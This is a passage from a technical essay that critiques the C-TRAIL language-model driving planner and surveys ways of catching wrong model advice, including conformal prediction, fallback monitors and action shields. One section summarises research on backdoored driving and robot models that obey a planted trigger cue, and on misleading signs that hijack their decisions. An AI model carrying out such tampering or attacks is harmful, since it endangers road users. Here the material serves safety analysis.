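where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It acts as a gate that lets c_LLM through when c_kin is well above the threshold η, halves it when the two are equal and suppresses it below that. The constant κ sets how abruptly this happens. With κ = 10 and η = 0.5, for example, a c_kin of 1 keeps 99% of c_LLM and a c_kin of 0.3 keeps 12%. The paper's list of settings gives neither constant.

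The gate has two problems. First, the car observes the state that follows an action only after acting, so it cannot make this comparison before the decision. If the program compares the prediction with the current state instead, the gate gives the highest score to doing nothing. Braking that changes the speed by 4 metres per second and the acceleration by 4 metres per second squared would score 0.76, while keeping speed would score 1. Second, none of the four terms involves another vehicle, so the gate tests whether the car can carry out an action but not whether the action is safe. A smooth lane change into an occupied lane scores the same as one into an empty lane.

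### The Dirichlet prior does not flatten

C-TRAIL turns the five recommended actions into a prior by drawing it at random from a Dirichlet distribution, the kind of distribution that AlphaZero uses for its noise. The parameter for each action is

α(a) = (v(a) + 0.1)·(1 + 1.5·C)

where v(a) is the action's share of the votes. According to Cui and colleagues, high trust gives a peaked prior and low trust a flat one that encourages exploration.

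The formula does not do this. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by the sum of all of them, so the factor 1 + 1.5·C cancels. If all five votes are for "left", its parameter is 1.1 times this factor and each of the others is 0.1 times it. The average prior for "left" is therefore 1.1/1.5 = 0.733 at any level of trust. C only changes how much individual draws vary around this average:

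| Unanimous vote for "left" | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| average P(left) | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| standard deviation of P(left) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| average entropy of a draw | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| chance that P(slower) is below 1% | 66% | 46% |

Draws at low trust vary more and are more peaked, because small Dirichlet parameters tend to give one action most of the probability. At zero trust, the draws have an average entropy of 0.46, compared with 1.61 for a uniform prior over five actions. "Slower" is also more likely to get almost no probability at zero trust than at full trust.

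A small change would make the prior behave as described. If C multiplied only the votes, the parameter would be

α(a) = C·v(a) + 0.1

and the average prior for "left" would fall from 0.733 at C = 1 to 0.6 at C = 0.5 and 0.2 at C = 0. This is the mixing form, with a weight of C/(C + 0.5) on the votes. Individual draws would still be peaked, so the planner should use the average directly instead of drawing at random.

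C-TRAIL draws one prior per decision and uses it at every node of the tree. The language model's output for the present situation therefore also guides choices several seconds ahead. If the prior favours "left" because of the slow van, it still favours "left" in simulated situations where the car has already moved over.

### What low trust does to the search

The selection rule uses C a second time, to scale the bonus:

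Q(a) + C·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

Cui and colleagues say that at low trust the search relies more on Q-values and exploration, but a low C shrinks the only term that makes the search explore. At C = 0, the rule picks the action with the highest Q(a).

Every Q(a) in C-TRAIL starts at zero. If the first simulated action earns a positive return and its average stays positive, a search with C = 0 will spend all 50 simulations on that action. The planner will then choose that action because it is the most visited. Which action comes first depends only on how the program breaks the initial tie, so low trust in the language model would leave the decision to something like the order of the actions in a list.

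The effect is weaker at moderate levels of trust but goes in the same direction. Suppose all five votes are for "left", whose simulated returns are 0.5 above the default. At C = 0.89, "slower" needs a prior of about 0.10 for PUCT to try it within 50 simulations, and about 21% of draws give it that much. At C = 0.43, it needs about 0.18, and only about 12% of draws give it that much. When trust falls by about half, the planner is about half as likely to check the action that the language model left out.

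This also matters when the language model's answer is late or C falls below a threshold. C-TRAIL is then supposed to search without the model's guidance, which the paper calls "exploration-dominant" search. Setting C to zero would not achieve this, so the program would have to switch to another rule, such as UCT, which tries all five driving actions before comparing them.

### Learning from the outcome of each action

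After the car has acted, C-TRAIL updates the trust score for each vehicle. If the vehicle is still visible, the program computes a fresh score from the new answers. If not, it keeps the old one. It then moves the agreement part of the score slightly towards a neutral value of 0.5:

c_new = γ_t·c + (1 − γ_t)·0.5, with γ_t = 0.95 + 0.05·σ(κ_r·r)

r is the reward the car has just received, and κ_r sets how strongly that reward affects the update. γ_t is close to 1 after a high reward, so trust hardly changes, and close to 0.95 after a very low one.

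The reward can therefore have only a small effect. Even the worst possible outcome lowers a trust score of 0.9 only to 0.88, and if the vehicle is visible, a fresh score replaces that one a step later. If trust is below 0.5, a crash raises it, for example from 0.20 to 0.215. A rule meant to learn from failures should lower trust whether it starts high or low, but only if the car had followed the language model's advice, because a collision after the planner overruled the model is no reason to trust the model less.

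At each step the program keeps 70% of the old Dirichlet parameters and adds 30% of the new ones, which makes the prior less dependent on five random answers. If the situation stays the same and the answers are independent, the smoothed votes are about as reliable as those from 28 answers. But the prior also reacts more slowly when the situation changes. If the advice switches from a unanimous "left" to a unanimous "slower", the average prior after one update is still 0.53 for "left" and 0.27 for "slower", and "slower" takes the lead only after the second update.

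Cui and colleagues tested several update rates, meaning the weight given to new parameters. On the highway, the planner succeeded in 84.5% of runs at a rate of 0.1, 88.3% at 0.3 and 78.2% at 0.9. Keeping some weight on the old parameters evidently helps, at least in runs that last ten seconds.

### Can training adjust the trust score?

C-TRAIL also has a training phase with two losses. The first is the trust loss,

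L_trust = average of C·(Q − R)²

where Q is the value the search predicted and R is the return the car actually received. A wrong prediction costs more when C is high. The paper describes this as pushing a neural network, the encoder, to lower its trust output when predictions are wrong.

According to the paper's formulas, however, the program computes C from vote counts and measured speeds, neither of which depends on the encoder's weights. GPT-4o produces the votes, and C-TRAIL does not train GPT-4o. The trust loss therefore cannot change C unless the program also treats constants such as κ and η as trainable.

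If training could change C, this loss would still be unsuitable. The squared error is never negative, so lowering C never raises the loss, and C = 0 minimizes it for every decision, even when the advice is good. A loss such as (C − y)², where y is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, would avoid this problem. If the advice is right 70% of the time in some kind of situation, the average loss is lowest at C = 0.7, so C would again measure how often the advice is right, as it did in Advise.

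The second loss trains the policy:

L_policy = average of −C·min(ρ·A, clip(ρ)·A) + λ_KL·KL(P‖π_Q)

The first term is PriorZero's clipped PPO objective multiplied by C, where A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The policy therefore learns faster from the outcome when trust is high. The KL term pulls the prior P towards π_Q, a softmax of the search values, whereas PriorZero's KL penalty keeps its policy close to the original language model. Because C doesn't scale the KL term in C-TRAIL, the prior moves mainly towards π_Q when trust is low, which is sensible if the search values are sound.

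However, when P comes first in the KL term, the term reacts only weakly if the prior gives almost no probability to an action that the search favours. If the search never tried "slower", that action still has its default value, and the KL term may even lower its prior further.

*Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) also weights PPO updates by trust, in a system where language models write questions, answer them and grade the answers. Each answer's weight is the product of the question's quality score, the validator's confidence and the judge's confidence, with a floor of 0.1. The floor keeps uncertain examples in training. For example, three scores of 0.3 would give a weight of 0.027, which the floor raises almost fourfold. C-TRAIL has no such floor, so C can be negative if the five answers disagree about nearly every vehicle. The first term of the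 policy loss then makes the policy favour actions that turned out worse than expected.

It is also unclear what this training changes. The encoder turns the vehicles and their relations into a vector, weighting each relation in proportion to its trust. But the formulas for the prior and the selection rule depend only on the votes and C, not on this vector. The program must contain a connection between the two that the published equations leave out.

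### Results on simulated and recorded traffic

Cui and colleagues tested C-TRAIL in four simulated scenarios and on drone recordings of German highways and roundabouts. Each run had ten steps, one per second. On the simulated highway, C-TRAIL succeeded in 88.3% of runs, compared with 73.2% for DiLu, the best earlier planner, which also uses a language model. At intersections, the figures were 84.2% and 64.0%. Adding lanes or making traffic denser than in training lowered C-TRAIL's success rate by an average of 1.7 points and DiLu's by 8.4. With the older GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4o, C-TRAIL still succeeded in 86.6% of highway runs, so the rest of the system seems to matter more than the choice of language model.

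They then removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Version | Highway | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full C-TRAIL | 88.3 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 84.2 |
| no smoothing over time | 82.3 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| no trust weighting | 72.4 | 70.1 | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| no Dirichlet prior | 63.5 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 55.3 |

Removing the prior hurt performance the most, which agrees with the household experiments, although here the search had only five actions to choose from. Even without its prior, C-TRAIL reached 63.5% on the highway, compared with 22.3% for plain tree search, though the latter was tested in the harder version with more traffic. The language model therefore seems to help in another way too, perhaps through the encoder.

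To remove trust weighting, the researchers set every vehicle's trust score to 1 in the encoder. They did not test a version with a constant C in the prior and the selection rule. The drop of 15.9 points on the highway is therefore evidence that discounting doubtful relations helps, but not that the trust-scaled bonus or the Dirichlet formula works.

A test with constant trust would matter because too much advice can do harm. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, studied agents that ask a language model for advice at a given step only if the predicted benefit exceeds the cost. The agent follows the answer only if it does not conflict with its own value estimates. In two grid-world tasks, an agent that always asked did worse than one that never asked. Selective asking raised the average return by about 0.03 on one task, with roughly 80 calls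 instead of 3,400, but made no measurable difference on the other.

Shihab and colleagues then gave other agents the same number of calls. Asking selectively beat asking at random times in only one of four comparisons, and it never clearly beat using up the calls early. The benefit came from asking rarely, with little sign that the agent chose good times to ask. C-TRAIL's gains could likewise come from reducing the language model's influence overall, rather than from a trust score that detects bad advice.

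### Filtering wrong relations

The best evidence that C-TRAIL's trust score detects errors is the accuracy of the relations. Without filtering, GPT-4o placed 63.4% of the vehicles correctly on average over the four scenarios. Accuracy rose to 75.6% among the relations that passed the kinematic check, and to 86.1% with the full trust score. The planner's average success rate rose from 70.7% to 86.2%.

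Filtering raises the accuracy of the relations from 63.4% to 86.1%. If the filter only removes relations and does not correct them, it must remove at least 26% of them to do this, even if it never removes a correct one. The paper does not report how many it removed. The planner could also avoid the need for a filter by calculating the relations itself, without a language model. The prompt already contains the coordinates of every vehicle, and the researchers used such measurements to work out the correct relations when they scored the model.

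In another test, Cui and colleagues replaced 40% of the model's relations with random wrong ones from the fourth step on. The trust score fell from 0.87 to 0.43 over the next six steps, while in normal runs it settled at 0.89. They attribute the fall to the system detecting a mismatch between the predicted relations and the observed motion. But in the formulas, the agreement score compares the answers only with one another, and the kinematic score depends only on the recommended action.

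Random errors are easy to detect by checking whether answers agree, because they rarely coincide. If they affect each of five otherwise identical answers independently, the formula gives an average agreement score of about 0.36, close to the observed 0.43. The score would fall to that level in a single step, since visible vehicles are rescored each time, so the slower decline must have another cause. If the model instead makes the same mistake in all five answers, for example by always confusing left and right, the score stays at 1. The experiment did not include such systematic errors, which are more dangerous for a planner that relies on agreement.

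C-TRAIL coped better than the other planners with aggressive traffic, in which 30% of the other vehicles cut in suddenly, less than 15 metres away. Its success rate on the highway fell from 88.3% to 79.6%, while DiLu's fell from 73.2% to 58.4%.

### What counts as success, and how long it takes

None of these success rates measures safety directly. A run succeeds if the planned path stays within 2 metres of a reference path, and the paper's four metrics do not include collisions. In the paper's example prompt, neighbouring lanes are 4 metres apart, so a car 2 metres off could be driving on the lane marking. A car could also follow the reference path closely and hit a vehicle that behaves differently than it did in the reference run. A car that brakes safely behind the van would count as a failure if the reference path overtakes the van.

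Speed is another obstacle on real roads, where traffic can't pause during planning as the simulations could. One decision on the highway took 18.0 seconds, of which the language model took 13.4, the search 3.8 and the trust calculations 0.8. A car travelling at 24 metres per second covers about 430 metres in that time. Cui and colleagues intend C-TRAIL to make a new plan every 5 to 10 seconds, while a conventional controller steers the car ten times a second. The measured decision time is too long even for this schedule, unless the planner reuses old answers or runs a faster language model in the car.

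### Why the remaining runs failed

Cui and colleagues sorted the failures into the three groups Zhao and colleagues had used for their household robot. Averaged over simulated and recorded highways and roundabouts, 47.7% of failures were policy errors, 33.3% were model errors and 19.0% were mapping errors.

In a typical policy error, the prior gives similar probabilities to conflicting actions, and the search values swing back and forth between them. One such run ended with the car accelerating towards a vehicle directly ahead. More simulations could help, provided that they correctly show acceleration ending in a collision. In a mapping error, the language model correctly recommends an action, such as "turn left", but the program translates it into a different one, such as keeping speed. A trust score does not help in this case because the advice was right.

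Model errors caused 35.8% of the failures in simulation at roundabouts and 28.6% of those on the highway. In one of these failures, the trust filter removed an approaching vehicle from the planner's representation of the road, although the sensors had detected it correctly, and the planner assumed that the lane was clear. According to the published formula for the encoder, low trust should remove only the vehicle's relation and leave its measured position and speed in place, so the program evidently removed more. No amount of search could reveal the mistake once the vehicle was missing. When the language model's description of a vehicle is in doubt, the planner should discard the description but keep the vehicle in every simulation.

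## Detecting a wrong prior in time, and what the system does next

To follow that rule before the car moves, the planner needs a sign that the description may be wrong. It can check whether repeated answers agree, how confident the model is, whether the model's claims fit the sensor data, and how earlier advice turned out. These signs reveal different errors, and some are available only after the car has acted.

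### Agreement among samples

C-TRAIL's trust score relies on agreement among five answers, which exposes occasional errors but not those that the model repeats every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the difference on trivia and science questions. They drew 15 extra answers to each question from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and separated the errors that all 15 answers repeated from those that varied. The table shows how well several signals tell errors from correct answers. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions:

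| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| disagreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| low token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| classifier reading the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Disagreement fails in the right-hand column partly by definition, since an error that every sample repeats produces no disagreement. But the other signals also became weaker. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking for disagreement therefore misses a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

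*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that checking for agreement among a model's answers can miss a large share of its errors on hard questions. Participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers to each of a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. With the full GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority was wrong in 52% of all cases, so an alarm triggered by agreement below 80% would have missed about 71% of the errors. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate, the same alarm would have missed a little under half.

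The percentages will not carry over to highway driving, because these models date from April 2025 and choosing a lane is usually easier than graduate physics. But the comparison between the two models suggests that a designer who picks the language model with the most consistent answers may get one that is no more accurate and whose errors are harder to notice. Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, but here it cut the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

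### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A planner can also ask the model how sure it is. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked this of one flagship model from each of six companies as they answered questions from a folder of financial documents. The models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In a separate quiz on reading charts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84% of the questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 98, while Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 97% correctly and stated an average of 89.

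*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found the same pattern in a test of whether six frontier models can recognise a young author. For five of the models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed reliably between models, so a confidence threshold of 80 would become stricter or looser whenever the model changed.

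Part of the problem is that models favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received almost no confidence when the prompt attributed them to the user, but up to 60% when it attributed them to the model. A driving planner could therefore present the model's recommended action as another driver's suggestion before asking the model for a probability. This takes an extra call and cannot help if the model lacks the relevant fact.

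If the provider reports token probabilities, they are available without another call. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The entropy of their token probabilities distinguishes right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

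A certainty threshold still misses many confident errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then changed the surrounding prompt, for example to the voice of a child asking for help with a school project. This made some answers wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated errors from correct answers, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probability or by agreement in meaning among samples. In one test, about a fifth of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 for the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 for the version trained to follow instructions.

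These errors depended strongly on the prompt's wording. Of the high-certainty errors that Mistral made on trivia questions under either of two prompts, only 28% occurred under both. Chance would have produced 5%, so some of the errors are stable, but most disappeared or lost their certainty when the prompt changed. If a planner can make five calls, five different descriptions of the road will probably give it more information than the same description sent five times.

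### Asking a second model

A second language model can check the first, but they may make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the problem into accuracy and correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁·p₂ + corr·√( p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂) )

where corr is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model approves 10% of dangerous lane changes and the second approves 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of dangerous lane changes get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, it is 2.9%, and with 0.26, it is 2.2%.

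Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs from the same model family and from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's activations. Mixing families made little difference to how often false claims got past both models, which happened 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer should measure the pair in question instead of relying on which companies made the models. When the researchers used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

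Tan, Sun and colleagues were more optimistic. Llama-3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time. The difference is probably due to the form of the question, since a free-text question has many possible wrong answers and a true-or-false question has only one. Multiple choice also leaves little room for different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

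A planner with five actions is closer to the multiple-choice case, so it might get more independent information by prompting the second model to describe the traffic freely than by prompting it to approve "left".

Even in a large committee, every model can be wrong on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same questions to 67 models and found that all of them were wrong on 5.2% of the mathematics problems and 12.7% of the free-response science questions. The mathematics figure comes from only 17 problems, but it is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. If all the models are wrong in different ways, their disagreement can still signal an error, but voting cannot produce the right action.

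A weak checker also raises false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that model judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark correct answers as wrong whenever their own answers would have been incorrect.

Some errors that models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and if two models each accept both, they share that mistake. This check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the test. In the remaining cases, at least one model consistently reversed the facts, which no check for contradictions can detect.

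### Measurements and outcomes

A car can use its sensors instead of a language model to check a language model's output. If the model places a vehicle on the left and the radar places it on the right, one comparison exposes the error, even if all five answers repeat it. The comparison takes milliseconds, happens before the car acts, and can catch reversed relations, impossible manoeuvres and lane changes into a visible car. C-TRAIL's kinematic check is much narrower because it ignores the other vehicles.

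Measurements miss anything the sensors cannot detect, such as the motorcycle in front of the van. They also cannot check a prediction, such as whether the driver behind will make room, until the outcome is known, and by then the car has already moved.

Detecting a bad prior from outcomes is also slow. Suppose a good prior leads to an unpleasant surprise in 10% of steps and a bad prior in 40%. By Bayes' theorem, each surprise multiplies the odds that the prior is bad by 4, and each uneventful step multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the odds start at 1 to 99, it typically takes about 15 steps for a bad prior to look as likely as a good one. At one step per second and 25 metres per second, the car travels 375 metres in that time. Starting from odds of 1 to 9 reduces this to about seven steps but causes more false alarms. Either way, the method can detect only errors that recur and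 that the car survives, such as a language model's misjudgments of drivers in a new city, and a fatal lane change could happen before it detects anything.

### Conformal prediction

All these signals produce scores, and the designer still has to decide which score is low enough to worry about. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold from examples. It returns a set of actions that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%, even if the language model's probabilities are not calibrated.

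Suppose engineers collect 19 highway situations, establish the best action in each, and record the probability that the language model gave to it. They subtract each probability from 1 to get a score that is high when the model did badly. For N examples and a 90% target, the rule takes the score at position (N + 1)·0.9 in ascending order, rounded up. Here that is the 18th of 19, which corresponds to the second-lowest probability. If the two lowest probabilities are 0.04 and 0.15, the threshold is 0.15, and the planner keeps every action with at least that probability:

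| New situation | keep speed | faster | slower | left | right | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.01 | left |
| B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.02 | left, slower, keep speed |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | left |

In situation B, the set has three members, so the model's advice is not clear enough for the planner to follow. If "slower" is the best action in situation C, the method has failed without warning. The guarantee allows this in up to 10% of situations on average, so all the failures could occur in one rare and dangerous kind of situation.

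*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method in KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the language model lists four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model gives to each of the five. The robot acts if the resulting set contains only one option and otherwise asks a person to choose. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces requests for help further by training the language model to produce smaller sets.

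The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples. With 19 examples, about one set in a hundred would produce a threshold that covers the right action 70% of the time or less. With 400 examples, the number Ren and colleagues used, about one set in a hundred would produce a threshold that covers it about 86% of the time or less. They set a slightly stricter internal target to make up for this variation.

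Plans with several steps need another adjustment. If the set of actions at each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance of including the right one, all ten sets include it only 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. This restores the guarantee for the whole task, but it lowers the threshold, so the sets grow and the robot asks for help more often.

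A car cannot wait for a person to answer. It could hand control to a simpler planner whenever the set contains more than one action, or it could make the search simulate every action in the set. In situation B, "slower" and "keep speed" would then each get some of the 50 simulations. The search should not discard the actions outside the set, because the right action is missing from the set up to 10% of the time.

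The coverage guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples and that the model processes them in the same way. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models fixed and changed only the temperature or numerical precision, which an operator might do to save memory or time. They calibrated eight small models for 90% coverage on a difficult multiple-choice test. In one deployed setting, coverage was 90.2% when calibration had used the same setting, but averaged 63.9% when it had used a different one and was 50.8% in the worst case.

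Situation B shows how this happens. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which lowers "keep speed" from 0.16 to 0.065 and removes it from the set, although the model's assessment of the road has not changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting that might occur and use the most cautious threshold. This makes the sets larger and protects only against the listed settings, not against a new kind of junction, snow, or a planner whose decisions lead it into situations unlike the examples.

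### Errors caused on purpose

An attacker can choose situations where the usual statistics fail. Misleading text or objects in the scene can cause a model that reads camera images to make confident errors. A model trained on tampered data can behave normally until a particular cue appears. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao et al., 2024) tested this kind of tampering on language models for driving and household robots. The models made the attacker's chosen decision in most tests where the cue was present, and in nearly all tests in some settings. *CHAI* (2025) reports that misleading signs in view changed the decisions of driving and drone models in most tests.

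Agreement among the five answers gives little protection, because they all come from the same image or the same altered model. A second model with different training data may not have been tampered with, but its input still contains the misleading sign. Conformal calibration does not help if the calibration examples lack the cue. The model would still reach 90% on those examples, but the guarantee would not apply to the scenes the attacker picks.

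Checks against radar or a map are more useful here, because a painted sign does not change the measured distance to the next car. But if the language model also supplies the world model or the evaluator, the same sign can corrupt those as well as the prior. The designer should therefore not let the language model override measurements or change safety limits.

### How far the car travels in the meantime

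After Cui and colleagues corrupted the language model's answers, C-TRAIL's trust score took six seconds to fall by about half, and a single decision took 18 seconds. The table shows how far a car travels in such delays at 25 metres per second. It also shows the gap it would need behind a van travelling at 17 metres per second if it can only start braking after the delay:

| Delay (s) | Distance travelled (m) | Gap needed (m) |
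|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 37 |
| 1 | 25 | 59 |
| 6 | 150 | 184 |
| 18 | 450 | 484 |

The last column assumes that the van suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

gap = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the car and the van, t is the delay, and b and B are their decelerations, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. With no delay, the car would need a gap of 34 metres. Drivers on a busy highway don't keep a gap of 184 metres, let alone 484, so whatever prevents the collision can't wait for a trust score like this one and has to run many times a second without the language model.

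### A verified fallback planner

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the system it controls. It pairs a capable controller that can't be fully verified with a simple, verifiable one, and a small monitor switches between them. In a car, the capable controller would be the tree search with its language-model prior, and the simple fallback might only brake and stay in lane.

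Before each action, the monitor computes every state the car could reach before the next check. It allows the action only if all of these states are recoverable, meaning that the fallback planner can avoid a collision from them under stated assumptions. Otherwise the fallback planner takes over. The car stays in recoverable states because it starts in one, each permitted action leads to another, and the fallback planner never leaves the set. Since this holds for any prior, including one written by an attacker, the monitor does not try to judge whether the prior is wrong.

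It also handles late answers from the language model. Each permitted action leaves the car in a state that the fallback planner is proven to handle, so the model can take 18 seconds to reply or never reply. C-TRAIL instead falls back on tree search without the model's guidance, and no such proof exists for that search.

The proof holds only if its assumptions about the physical world are true. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the gap it needs with a one-second delay rises from 59 to 111 metres. A monitor still set for dry asphalt will approve actions after which the fallback planner cannot prevent a collision. The proof also requires that the sensors detect the van and that the van stop no faster than its brakes allow, which it could do by hitting something.

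If the monitor is set to allow for harder braking by other drivers, the fallback planner interrupts more often and the car leaves larger gaps, which other cars will cut into. The designer also needs a rule for handing control back, with some extra margin so that the car doesn't keep switching between the two planners. Braking in lane is a reasonable fallback behind a van on a highway, but it can be dangerous in the middle of a junction, where it is much harder to find a simple action that is always safe. An attacker who cannot cause a crash may still be able to make the car stop repeatedly.

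With such a monitor in place, the trust score no longer has to prevent collisions. It can still improve the driving by controlling when the system uses the language model's advice, and errors in the score then cause delays.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A filter can use the same recoverable states to remove individual actions and leave the rest of the decision to the search. Alshiekh and colleagues called this a shield in 2018 and used it to keep learning programs from breaking formal safety rules.

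Suppose the gap to the van is 62 metres, and each action lasts one second before the planner can change it. "Faster" and "slower" change the speed by 2 metres per second. The braking formula gives minimum gaps of 69 metres for "faster", 59 for "keep speed" and 50 for "slower", so the filter removes "faster" and allows the other two. It also removes "left" if a lane change would force a car coming up behind to brake harder than the braking limit assumed in the rules.

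The filter should check actions inside the tree as well as the final choice. Otherwise, the search may use most of its 50 simulations on an action that the car cannot take. Checking five actions at each of ten steps in 50 simulations takes at most 2,500 checks, which is feasible if each check is a short calculation.

If the action the prior favours is blocked, the prior gives little guidance on the others. For example, if the prior is 0.96 for "left" and 0.01 for each of four other actions, removing "left" and rescaling gives those four 0.25 each. The search then has to compare them without help from the prior, which is manageable with four driving actions but not with hundreds of household actions.

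The rules must always leave at least one action. If one rule forbids braking because a truck is close behind and another forbids keeping speed because of the van, the filter blocks every action unless one rule has priority. The filter also protects only against dangers that someone has written into it. To protect the hidden motorcyclist, it would have to treat the unseen space in front of the van as occupied, which would prevent many safe overtaking manoeuvres. It does not block safe but foolish plans, such as staying behind the van for an hour.

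### Bounding the loss from bad advice

Algorithms with advice address that kind of loss. They use a prediction of unknown quality and have two guarantees, one for when the prediction is right and one for when it is as wrong as possible.

Suppose each second behind the van adds one unit of penalty for delay, and overtaking adds ten units once, for fuel and effort. The van may turn off at any moment. A driver who knew when would wait if the van was going to leave within ten seconds, and otherwise overtake immediately. Without any prediction, the driver can wait nine seconds and overtake at the start of the tenth. The total penalty is then never more than twice the ideal, since the worst total is 19 units when 10 would have been enough.

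Now a language model predicts whether the van will stay. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar analysed this problem in 2018, in the form of a skier who can rent or buy skis. Their rule has a parameter θ between 0 and 1, and a smaller θ means more trust in the prediction. If the model predicts that the van will stay for at least ten seconds, the car overtakes at the start of second 10·θ. If the model predicts that the van will leave sooner, the car waits until second 10/θ. The cost is at most 1 + θ times the ideal if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/θ times the ideal if it is wrong:

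| θ | Prediction right | Any prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |

With θ = 0.2 and a prediction that the van will stay, the car waits one second and then overtakes, for a total of 11 units. If the van would have left after two seconds, the ideal total was 2, so the car's total was 5.5 times the ideal. Unlike C-TRAIL's trust score, θ has an exact meaning, because the designer can work out from it how much a wrong prediction can raise the total in return for a given saving.

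A tree search can get a similar guarantee by reserving part of its budget. If 20% of the simulations go to a separate search without the prior, the total needed is at most five times what that search would need alone. If the prior is good, the total is 1.25 times what the guided search would need alone. With 50 simulations, the reserved ten are enough for UCT to try each of the five driving actions twice at the root. Rosin's mixture of two thirds predictor and one third uniform involves a similar trade-off.

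These guarantees apply to quantities that add up, such as time, fuel and computation. They are unsuitable for road safety, where a guarantee of at most six times the unavoidable number of crashes would be useless. The reserved search also uses the same world model and evaluator as the guided search, so it protects against a bad prior but not against bad value estimates. Algorithms with advice are therefore best used to choose among actions that the filter has already allowed.

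### Having the model write a heuristic beforehand

Another option is to have the language model write a program that guides the search. Engineers test the program before the car or robot starts work, and the planner never calls the model during operation.

*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests this on planning problems with exact rules and no hidden information, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The LLM-generated programs compute a heuristic, which estimates how many steps remain from a given state to the goal. The heuristic serves as a value estimate rather than an action prior but, like a prior, it guides where the search looks first. The planner uses greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

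For each of eight types of problem, they sent the same request to a language model 25 times, ran the resulting Python programs on up to 99 training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. They then tested it on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. The largest block-stacking task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. The table gives the number of test tasks solved, out of 720:

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved |
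|---|---|---|
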